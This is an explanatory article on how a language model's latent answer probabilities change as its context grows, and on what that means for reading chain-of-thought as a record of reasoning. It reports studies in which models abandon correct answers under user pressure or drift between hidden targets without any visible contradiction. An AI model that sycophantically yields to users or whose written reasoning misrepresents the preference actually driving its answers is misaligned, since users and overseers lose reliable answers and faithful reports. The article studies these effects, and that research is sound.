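# Latent belief consistency in language models as their context grows

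## What is a latent belief, and what would it mean for it to stay consistent?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can favour an answer before it writes one. Just before it replies to a multiple-choice question, for example, it already gives some options a higher probability than others. These probabilities are the model's latent belief. The belief may change as the user or the model adds more text. It is consistent if it changes only in the way the new text justifies.

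Latent belief consistency matters mainly because people tend to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before a final answer, as a record of how the model reached that answer. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, argue that this interpretation is reliable only if the underlying belief changes along with the text. The text would be a poor guide to the model's preference if that preference settled before the reasoning began, or if it fluctuated while the written argument moved steadily toward one answer.

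### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The user's question, any instructions from the developer and whatever the model has already written form one sequence of tokens, called the context. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model processes this sequence. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers produced during these computations are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come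 next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

A selection rule then picks one token, either by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding, or "temperature zero") or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation. The same loop produces a chain of thought, so each reasoning token becomes part of the input the model uses to compute the next.

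### What can exist before it is written

During training, developers set the model's weights, the numerical parameters that govern these computations. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and only the context varies. In models that read from left to right, the activation vector at position *t* depends only on the first *t* tokens, so h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t) (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different token sequences also give different activations, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. The text and the activations therefore determine each other, so the activations cannot contain any fact about a particular conversation that its tokens don't determine.

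*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this to secrets. In its example, a user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". Across many games at temperature zero, every run contains the same tokens and so the same activations. If the user then asks for the number, with random sampling switched on for that reply alone, one run may produce a 3 and another a 7. The runs cannot have held different numbers beforehand, because they were identical until the sampler picked a token.

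A random choice therefore leaves no record in the model until a token adds it to the context. Before that, the model can hold only what the context already determines, which may be a lot. For example, it may strongly favour 7 in every run as soon as it has read the instructions. Shkolnikov allows for this and claims only that a later report of "7" does not by itself show that the model had committed to 7 earlier.

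"Written" here means written anywhere the model can read it. Some models produce a chain of thought that the user never sees, and a number chosen there counts as written for as long as those tokens stay in the context. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard this hidden reasoning between turns, so any secret that existed only there is lost.

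Identical text also gives identical activations only up to small rounding differences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and in a long chain of thought this may change everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, always taking the most likely token. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), following an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of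 the variation that users notice to the way servers group requests into batches, and describes custom software that removes it. Nothing in these findings suggests that a model could use rounding errors to hide information.

### Writing the belief down as B(c)

For a context *c*, the latent belief B(c) is a probability distribution over a finite set of answers *A*, such as the four options of a multiple-choice question. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for a guessing game, with one distribution over the ten candidate targets after each turn.

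The probability B(c) assigns to an answer is the model's degree of belief in it. Commitment is a stronger notion. A model that assigns 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 to four options slightly favours the first but is hardly committed to it. A model that assigns 0.94 to one option may be committed, provided that option stays the most probable as the text grows. A single measurement of B(c) therefore cannot establish commitment. A single written answer is even weaker evidence, because sampling can produce "Option A" whether the model assigns that option 0.28 or 0.94.

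Researchers have three main ways of reading B(c):

- They can ask in a branch: copy the context, put the question in the copy, record the reply or its probabilities, and leave the main context as it was.
- They can score continuations, comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer as the next piece of text.
- They can probe the activations, which means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict the answer from the model's internal numbers.

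Scoring needs a correction, because some probability always goes to continuations that are not answers at all. The usual remedy is to divide by the total that the answers receive:

B(c)(a) = P(a | c) / Σ P(a′ | c), with the sum running over all answers a′ in *A*.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) takes this step for yes-or-no questions. It defines a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition as the probability that the model assents divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. This excludes evasive replies.

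These methods can give different results. A question in a branch is added text, and Shkolnikov objects that the reply shows what the model favours after reading the question, which may differ from what it favoured before. Wording also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) found that models that correctly answered that each face of a fair die has a probability of one in six still gave 1 far too high a probability when they had to continue "The die lands on face". The two tasks are not quite comparable, since one can know that a die is fair and still have a habit of writing "1". But the discrepancy is a good reason to check how researchers obtained any belief they report.

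### Consistent does not mean unchanging

A model's latent belief stays consistent as its context grows if the later belief is the one that follows from the earlier belief and the text added in between. For example, suppose a museum has borrowed a painting from one of four cities (Lisbon, Oslo, Prague or Riga), and the question is which one. A model's latent belief might be as follows, where each context contains the one before it.

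| Context | Lisbon | Oslo | Prague | Riga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁: the question alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| c₂: adds "The lender was not Lisbon." | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| c₃: adds "The museum opens at ten on weekdays." | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Between c₁ and c₂, the most probable city changes from Lisbon to Oslo, which is justified because the new sentence rules out Lisbon. The sentence gives no information about the other three cities, so their probabilities should stay in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 and now sum to 1, as they do. If the model had kept Lisbon at 0.40, its belief would have been stable but inconsistent.

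Between c₂ and c₃ the favoured answer changes again, from Oslo to Prague, though the added text about opening hours gives no reason for the change. A change in the favoured answer that the added text does not justify is called drift. No sentence in c₃ contradicts another, so someone checking only the text would find nothing wrong. If Oslo had only fallen from 0.50 to 0.45 and still led, that would also be an inconsistency, but not drift.

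The example is easy because each added sentence either eliminates an option or has no bearing on the question. Most text does neither. If the next sentence were "The crate smelled of the sea", the belief should move away from Prague, but how far depends on how likely that sentence is for each city, which B(c) alone does not include. Showing clearly that a belief has drifted therefore requires either added text whose bearing on the answer is indisputable or a test that holds on average over many possible additions. One such test is the martingale condition, which requires the expected value of the next belief to equal the current one.

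### Is "belief" the right word?

Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but they doubt that every model has beliefs. On their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is in a defective state, while someone who only imagines it is not. In a model trained only to predict text, the internal states serve only to help with prediction, so a false state that predicts well is not defective. If human raters then reward truthful answers in further training, truth becomes part of the internal states' purpose, and the model may have beliefs.

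Herrmann and Levinstein are wary of inferring how a system works internally from what its training aims at. They note that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. They look instead for an internal representation that meets four standards, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer; coherent, obeying logic and staying the same when a sentence is reworded; uniform across subjects; and used by the model in producing its output. Their earlier work shows why such standards are needed. They tested probes that other researchers had built to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes scored above 80 per cent on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which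 showed that the probes had not found the model's beliefs about those facts.

A behavioural account is less demanding. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts a model as believing something if it consistently gives that answer, or an equivalent one, to a direct question. This criterion is close to one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Applied strictly, it would make it awkward to talk about inconsistent beliefs, because a model whose answers varied would have no belief on the matter.

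Researchers also disagree about whether a model ought to be coherent at all. Hofweber and colleagues think it ought to be if it was trained for truthfulness, but not if it was trained only on the mutually contradictory text of the internet. They base the first claim on James Joyce's 1998 proof that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, another set obeys them and is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. But this proof only covers beliefs held at one time. They conclude that norms for how beliefs should change over time do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the matter open, observing that models do pick up information from their context and that some stability within a single conversation may be reasonable to expect.

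This last disagreement bears on latent belief consistency, which is about change over time. Coherence at one time is hardly in question, since B(c) adds up to 1 by construction. The doubts of Hofweber and colleagues seem a good reason not to call a drifting model irrational, but they are a much weaker reason not to measure the drift. Anyone who reads a chain of thought as a record of reasoning assumes that the model's preference follows the text, and we can test that assumption whether or not the model is obliged to be rational.

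From here on, "latent belief" means B(c) as measured by a stated method. The term does not imply that the model aims at truth or is aware of anything. Two experiments that use different methods to measure B(c) may be measuring different things, even if both results are called beliefs.

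## How does this differ from not contradicting oneself?

Explicit consistency means that the statements in a context do not contradict one another, and anyone can check it by reading them. Latent belief consistency concerns the preference behind the statements, and a model can have either kind without the other. In the museum example, the belief drifted although the text contained no contradiction. The added sentences in that example came from outside the model, but the same thing can happen when the model writes them itself.

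### The Arctic bear and the panda

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a version of twenty questions. The model secretly picks an animal from a list, say an Arctic bear, and answers a user's yes/no questions about it. The user asks whether it is artificial (no), is a mammal (yes), is rare (yes) and has any white parts (yes). The same four answers are correct for a panda. If the model's most probable animal changes from the bear to the panda during the game, its answers remain correct and the transcript doesn't show the change.

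Luo and colleagues call this implicit inconsistency and contrast it with external inconsistency, their term for a failure of explicit consistency. External inconsistency occurs when two of the model's answers, a_i and a_j, cannot both be true:

a_i ∧ a_j ⊨ ⊥

The symbols mean that the two answers together imply a contradiction. Implicit inconsistency occurs when, at some turn *k*, the most probable candidate is no longer the original target e_t but some other candidate e′, although the two share the same answers:

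arg max b_k = e′ ≠ e_t, while f(q_i, e_t) = f(q_i, e′) for every question q_i before the final guess.

Here b_k is the latent belief at turn *k*, and f(q, e) is the true answer to question *q* about candidate *e*.

The condition on *f* hides the change and also makes it unjustified. Since every question has the same true answer for both animals, the answers give no reason to prefer the panda to the bear. If the bear was ahead before, it should still be ahead, so the change counts as drift.

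Both definitions are a little too narrow. The definition of external inconsistency compares answers in pairs, but some contradictions only appear when three answers are taken together. Suppose the candidates are the numbers 12, 15 and 40, and the model answers yes when asked whether its number is even, whether it is below 20 and whether it is a multiple of 5. Any two of these answers fit one of the numbers, but no number fits all three. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by telling the judge, another language model, to consider all the earlier answers together. The definition of implicit inconsistency requires that the answers not contradict each other, so it leaves out a model that changes its target and also contradicts itself. It is simpler to treat latent and explicit consistency as two separate properties, which gives four combinations.

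| | The answers fit together | The answers contradict one another |
|---|---|---|
| **The latent belief is consistent** | The model favours the bear throughout, says it has white parts and confirms the guess "Arctic bear". | The model favours the bear throughout, but says it has no white parts and then confirms the guess "Arctic bear". |
| **The latent belief is inconsistent** | The model's favoured animal changes from the bear to the panda, and every answer is true of both. | The model's favoured animal changes from the bear to an eagle. Having said that the animal is a mammal, the model now says it is a bird. |

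The top-right case is Luo and colleagues' own example of external inconsistency. The model should go on favouring the bear, even though someone who reads that the animal has no white parts should stop suspecting one, because the rules of the game require the model to keep its choice. A wrong answer about the bear is a mistake about bears and doesn't justify switching to another animal.

The bottom-left case, in which a model changes its target without contradicting itself, matters most for anyone who relies on transcripts. Luo and colleagues report that most of the models they tested changed target at least once in every game, including some models whose answers the judge found free of contradictions. In their fine-tuning experiment, the method that most reduced drift left the contradictions in place, so training can improve one kind of consistency without the other.

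### What a contradiction proves

In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) use twenty questions as a pure test of explicit consistency. The model receives a list of 80 to 100 nouns, each with the broader categories it belongs to, and must secretly pick one. A simulated user then asks up to 20 questions, such as whether the word is a type of mammal. After each reply, a program checks which words still fit all the answers so far. The model loses as soon as no word fits, for example if it says yes to a category that contains only words it has already excluded. In about one in five category questions, the simulated user asks something that earlier replies have already settled, only to see whether the model will contradict itself.

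Models do well at not contradicting themselves. Gemini 2.0 Pro completed 95.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction, compared with 91.2 per cent for the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82.5 per cent for Flash-Lite, the cheapest version.

A player can get a perfect score without ever picking a word. Before each reply, the player checks which words are still possible, then answers yes if all of them belong to the category in question, no if none do, and by coin toss if only some do. At least one word always remains possible, so the player never contradicts an earlier answer. A game without contradictions is therefore no evidence that the model had a secret word, let alone that it kept the same one.

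We can learn more from a lost game, though still not much. A model that keeps one word and answers every question about it correctly cannot lose, so a model that loses must have failed to do at least one of these, but we can't tell which. It may have switched words, or it may have kept "dog" throughout and misread the list of categories. The model has to follow that list, so if a dog is listed as a type of object, the model must say it is one, even though most people would not.

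### Keeping an answer under pressure

In twenty questions, the target stays unwritten until the end. Other tests start with a written answer and check whether the model sticks to it. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions on 44 subjects and challenged only the answers that were initially correct. They used eight kinds of challenge. Some only express doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appeal to experts or majority opinion, and two suggest a particular wrong answer. In one experiment they repeated the same challenge every round, and in another they used all eight in random order. A separate language model judged whether each reply was still correct.

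Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model at the start, at 85 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4o. Over the follow-up rounds, GPT-4o was more accurate, averaging 71 per cent to Claude's 63 per cent. So knowing the answer and keeping to it are partly separate abilities, at least in these models.

Li and colleagues also combine the rounds into one score, Σ s_i γ^i, where s_i is 1 if the answer in round *i* is correct and 0 otherwise. The discount γ is less than one half, so each round counts for more than all later rounds together. A model that is right twice and then wrong twice therefore scores higher than one that gives in only in the second of the four rounds. This is reasonable if early mistakes do the most harm, but the score still measures only written answers.

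A model's written answer may not match its latent belief. A model that gives in may still favour its first answer and be writing the other to agree with the user, while the probability a model gives to an answer it keeps repeating may have fallen from 0.94 to 0.40. Li and colleagues estimate confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens, which make up the words "The correct answer:" and the option that follows. The fixed format makes the first four tokens nearly certain, so an option with a probability of only 0.5 would get a confidence of about 0.87 (the fifth root of 0.5). The score also covers only the option the model wrote, so it does not give the distribution B(c).

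Starting only from correct answers has another consequence: every change counts as a failure. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also counts the wrong answers that a model repairs. It challenges the model without giving it any new information, lets it reply freely, and then reads its final answer from the probabilities of the four options. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *c* the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers and *k* the rate at which it abandons correct ones. The challenge then gains (1 − a)c and loses ak, so it improves accuracy when

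a < c / (c + k).

For example, if the correction rate is 30 per cent and the abandonment rate is 10 per cent, the challenge helps whenever fewer than 75 per cent of the first answers are correct. Allowing full replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 percentage points and changed the abandonment rate far less. This fits the idea that the reply itself can justify a change. The challenge contains no information, but the reasoning the model writes in response also adds text and may expose a real mistake.

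An answer can also persist because it is already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this with short moral stories that a model had to judge as wrong or acceptable. They first sampled each model's verdict on each story 21 times. They then inserted the model's less frequent verdict into the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and asked again without challenging it. A model that ignored the inserted verdict would give its usual verdict as often as before. The models gave it only 0.53 times as often, and 0.37 to 0.40 times as often when the inserted verdict came with a rationale. Repeating an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model favoured it before writing it.

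Huang and Zhang also found that how firm a model appears depends on the kind of pressure. When the user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in a matched conversation without that line. When the user only expressed mild doubt, the difference was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were 13 and 22 points. Across the ten models in their main comparison, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no relation to the ranking under doubt. A single score for keeping one's answers, like the one in *Firm or Fickle?*, averages over such differences.

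Even when a model's answer stays the same, measures of its confidence may change, sometimes in different directions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several of these measures on the same conversations. When the user just asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer again, its accuracy stayed flat but the confidence it stated in words fell. On the same turns, the probability it assigned to the text of its answer often rose. The probability that the model calls its own answer true when asked barely changed. Tran concludes that these measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. Checking whether a belief changed therefore requires using the same measure before and after the new text.

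### Agreement among samples and among layers

Two other well-known measures have "consistency" in their names but do not make this before-and-after comparison.

Self-consistency is a voting method that samples several chains of thought from one prompt and returns the most common final answer (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026). The samples show how a model's answers are distributed for a single starting context. In the museum example, a model might answer Oslo in all of 20 samples before the sentence about opening hours and Prague in all of 20 samples after it. Its belief would have drifted even though its samples agreed each time. Another model might split its answers between Oslo, Prague and Riga in the same proportions before and after. Its belief would be consistent despite the disagreement among its samples, since the opening hours are irrelevant. Repeated sampling can reveal drift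 only if it is done in both contexts and the results are compared.

Agreement among samples also does not show that the answer is right. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes that answer more likely to win a majority vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes wrong answers rarer but makes the remaining ones less varied, so samples can more easily agree on one of them. Agreement is less informative than it used to be. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that when a modern model already answers correctly most of the time, extra samples are nearly identical and add little.

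The other measure looks inside the model. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used a technique called the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. This gives a provisional answer for each layer. Their "internal consistency" is the share of earlier layers whose provisional answer matches the final one:

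(1 / (L − 1)) × Σ 1{ŷ^ℓ = ŷ^L}, with the sum running over layers ℓ = 1, …, L − 1.

If 24 of the first 31 layers in a 32-layer model give the same answer as the last layer, the score is about 0.77. Xie and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Mistral models on true-or-false questions and found that chains of thought leading to wrong answers tended to score lower. Giving high-scoring chains more weight in a vote improved accuracy by 1.8 to 4.9 per cent, depending on the model.

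The score therefore helps somewhat to predict errors, but all the layers process the same text, so a difference between two layers is not a change of belief over a conversation. It need not indicate hesitation either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the probability of the answer is usually close to chance in the early layers and often rises sharply near the end, so some disagreement occurs simply because the computation is unfinished in the earlier layers. The readings can also mislead. In one of Xie and colleagues' tasks, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90 per cent whatever the question, and they had to correct for this. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the leading word at one layer, and that information the model uses may never appear as a leading word.

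Xie and colleagues made one comparison between reasoning steps, in a preliminary experiment where they trained probes at the end of each step to tell true propositions from false ones. The probes became more accurate from step to step, so the correct answer became easier to recover from the activations as the reasoning grew. This doesn't show which answer the model itself favoured at each step.

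## What does probability theory require of a belief as text is added?

Probability theory requires the expected change in a belief to be zero, even when nobody can say exactly how far a new sentence should move it. In the museum example, someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow that the painting came from Oslo already has a reason to be more confident today, and the same reasoning applies if they expect to be less confident.

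### Deriving the martingale condition

Let P(x | c) be the probability that the next sentence is *x*, given the context *c*. By the law of total probability, the probability of an answer *a* is the average of its probabilities after each possible sentence, weighted by how likely each sentence is:

P(a | c) = Σ P(x | c) P(a | c, x), with the sum running over all possible sentences *x*.

If the latent belief consists of these probabilities, P(a | c) is B(c)(a) and P(a | c, x) is B(c, x)(a), so

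B(c)(a) = Σ P(x | c) B(c, x)(a) = E[B(c, x)(a)].

This is the martingale condition. A martingale is any quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as the money of a gambler playing a fair game.

For example, suppose the belief in Oslo is 0.50, and the next sentence has a 60 per cent chance of raising it to 0.70 and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.20. The average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50, as required. If the less favourable sentence would lower the belief only to 0.40, the average would be 0.58, and the initial 0.50 would be too low.

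The derivation assumes that the answer *a* refers to the same event throughout and that the sentences come from the same distribution P that supplies the beliefs. If a user picks sentences to persuade the model, the condition doesn't apply to the average over those sentences.

Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee latent belief consistency. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, and "The museum opens at ten" raises the belief in Oslo from 0.50 to 0.90, while "The museum opens at eleven" lowers it to 0.10. The average is still 0.50, but neither change is justified.

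### Final answers and forced answers

For a model that reasons before it answers, there are two natural ways to define B(c). One is to let the model continue from *c* many times and record how often it ends with each answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimates this distribution from sampled continuations at selected points along a chain of thought.

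The exact distribution of final answers satisfies the martingale condition however badly the model reasons. Both assumptions hold because the final answer is a single event and the continuations come from the model's own distribution. If 60 per cent of the continuations from *c* end in "Oslo" and we group them by their next sentence, the average share ending in "Oslo", weighted by each group's probability, is still 60 per cent.

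The other way is to use forced answers, which means interrupting the model at *c* and making it answer at once. These need not satisfy the condition, because nothing forces the answers a model gives when interrupted to agree with those it would reach by continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, work out how the two are related. Let π_t be the probability that a forced answer at step *t* is correct, and Φ_t the probability that the final answer will be correct. At the end of the chain the two are equal, so

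π_t − Φ_t = −E[Σ b_s], with the sum running over the steps *s* from *t* to the end,

where b_s is the expected change in π at step *s*. If forced answers are going to improve by 20 percentage points on average, for instance, the present forced answer is 20 points less likely to be correct than the final one. Unless later changes cancel out, a violation of the martingale condition therefore reveals a gap between what the model would say now and what it would end up saying. (Zhou and colleagues call π_t the model's "commitment", which is not how the word is used here.)

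An answer forced partway through a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to the answer it would eventually reach. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points in the reasoning of a small DeepSeek model where a forced answer to a mathematics problem was correct. At each point they inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer. Forced answers immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2 per cent of the time, and mostly repeated the inserted answer. When the model went on reasoning instead, its final answer was correct 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the inserted sentence.

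### Coherent but not committed

Suppose a model has to secretly pick one of the numbers 12, 35, 48 and 77 and answer questions about it. It gives each number a probability of 0.25. A user asks, "Is it even?" The model answers yes or no with equal probability, and then drops the numbers that its answer excludes.

| | 12 | 35 | 48 | 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
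| After "yes" (probability 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After "no" (probability 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average equals the original belief, so the model satisfies the martingale condition. If it continues this way, it will never contradict itself, and eventually only one number will be left. But the model had not committed to any number when the game began, and a different random draw would have left a different number.

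A second model gives 48 a probability of 1 from the start. It always says that its number is even, and its belief is the same before and after the reply, so it also satisfies the condition. Coherence and commitment are therefore different properties, and each needs its own test. To detect commitment, researchers have to tell a model to choose secretly and then check whether it keeps its choice.

The condition does rule out some models. Suppose a third model also gives each number 0.25, but answers yes 80 per cent of the time because it tends to agree with users. Its expected belief in 48 after the reply is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, which is higher than its current belief of 0.25. Before the reply, it would treat the four numbers as equally likely, but it would end up with an even number 80 per cent of the time.

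The coin-tossing player in twenty questions has a similar problem and satisfies the martingale condition only if each undecided question splits the remaining probability in half.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

In an early test of this condition on language models, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models an artificial series of random observations and let them continue it. They motivate the test with a drug trial in which a model has results for 50 of 100 patients. The model could predict the hundredth patient's result directly, or first invent results for the patients in between. The prediction should be the same on average, because invented patients provide no information about the drug. If the average changes, the model has in effect learned from its own inventions, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective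 hallucination".

The law of total probability doesn't guarantee this result, because each prediction is about a new patient rather than one fixed event. Falck and colleagues must also assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is true of their data by design.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, against a standard Bayesian calculation. Given 50 results resembling tosses of a possibly biased coin, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. The researchers suggest that small errors accumulate over a long series. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each item, it would go wrong at least once in 22 per cent of 25-item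 series and 63 per cent of 100-item series.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, apply the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They ask a model to write a long list of answers to the same question, one letter per line, each drawn independently from its own probabilities. Every letter becomes part of the context for the next. After *n* answers, they read the probability of each option as the next letter, which gives a belief θ_n. The martingale condition is then

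E[θ_{n+k} | the first *n* answers] = θ_n.

As in the drug trial, this is an additional requirement. It is reasonable because all the answers concern the same question and the earlier letters contain no new facts about it.

On commonsense questions, the average probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, shifted considerably over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The early shift violates the condition. The later stability doesn't prove that it holds, since the probabilities for individual lists could still change in ways that cancel out in the average.

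Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is to ask the question in the usual way a few times and put the resulting "seed answers" at the start of the list. The second is to fine-tune the model with what they call a self-consistency loss, which has nothing to do with majority voting. Let p^(k) be the model's predicted distribution for the answer *k* places ahead. The loss is

L = E[H(p^(k₂), p^(k₁))], where k₁ < k₂,

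and H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. Training treats the later prediction as a fixed target and adjusts the earlier one towards it, so that the model starts where it would otherwise have settled. The fine-tuning used only commonsense questions, but it also reduced drift on science and general-knowledge questions, both for Llama and for a second small model, Olmo-3-7B. Seed answers reduced drift as well.

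The accuracy figures for Llama, in per cent, make the settled belief look less impressive:

| How the answer was obtained | General knowledge | Science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| List without seed answers | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| List with one seed answer | 59.2 | 77.8 | 74.0 |
| List with five seed answers | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seed answers | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

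Kim and colleagues suggest that a model has a coherent "true" belief that it reaches only after some repetition. But without seeds, the lists gave the right answer to only half of the commonsense questions, while the same model answered 78 per cent correctly when asked normally. It seems more likely that writing a long list of letters is an odd task that changes the model's preferences, and that the seeds restore them.

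The paper also uses the law of total expectation to argue that adding seeds leaves the average final belief unchanged. This would follow if the seeds came from the list-writing prompt, but they come from the ordinary question, so the second assumption in the derivation fails.

Less drift did not always bring better calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Llama's average calibration error on commonsense questions fell from 0.107 to 0.067 with fine-tuning and five seeds, but its error on science questions rose from 0.125 to 0.194 with fine-tuning and one seed. Kim and colleagues therefore call the martingale condition necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning. A model can also satisfy the condition trivially. If it chose its first letter at random and copied that letter for the rest of the list, it would meet the condition perfectly,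 just like the model that sampled its way to one of four numbers.

### Can we predict which way a belief will move?

The lists contain no reasoning. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test beliefs during a chain of thought. If the martingale condition holds, a belief of 0.8 should be as likely to be revised up as down, once we take the size of the revisions into account. They therefore fit a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it:

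Δb = β₀ + β₁ b_prior + ε.

Here Δb is the later belief minus the earlier one, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero under the martingale condition. If it is positive, higher beliefs tend to be followed by larger upward changes, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if the score is 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 doesn't change on average, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.03 on average and a belief of 0.2 falls by 0.03.

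A score of zero doesn't show that the condition holds. If every belief rose by 0.1, the change would be perfectly predictable, but the slope would still be zero.

The main experiments tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of task. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves, with no special instructions, instructions to think critically, or instructions to argue only for their existing belief.

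With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall.

The three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning are puzzling because they all came from paper reviews in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief, an instruction that ought to produce the most entrenchment. Two of the three scores were statistically significant.

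A more serious difficulty is that the study may not measure the model's own beliefs. He and colleagues gave the model's reasoning to a second model, usually GPT-4o, and asked this judge how likely the proposition was after each step, rather than reading the first model's probabilities directly. The judge's prompt contains all the steps at once, with an instruction to consider only those up to the current one. If the conclusion nevertheless influenced the judge's early ratings, they would already lean in the direction of the later change, and the score would be positive even for a perfectly coherent reasoner. Other judges broadly agreed with GPT-4o, including two people whose ratings correlated with its ratings at 0.88 and 0.72. But the people did the same task as the judge models, so their agreement doesn't exclude a shared bias.

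It would be better to ask the model itself, in a branch after each step. He and colleagues avoided this because models' confidence is often poorly calibrated. In a more recent study, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in three fields and, for each case, 16 differently worded questions and decisions, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. For the most capable models, however, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the responses well, and the probabilities the models stated in words were relatively good measures of it.

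### Is a predictable change always a mistake?

The martingale condition faces a serious objection as a standard for reasoning. A perfectly coherent reasoner knows everything that follows from its evidence. Whether 8,633 is prime is a matter of arithmetic, so such a reasoner would immediately give a probability of 0 or 1. A real model has limited computation. It might start at 0.7, try some divisors, find that 8,633 = 89 × 97 and drop to 0. The chain of thought has added computation but no new evidence, and anyone who knew the factors could have predicted the change. Reasoning is supposed to produce such changes, so if it works, beliefs should move predictably towards the right answer.

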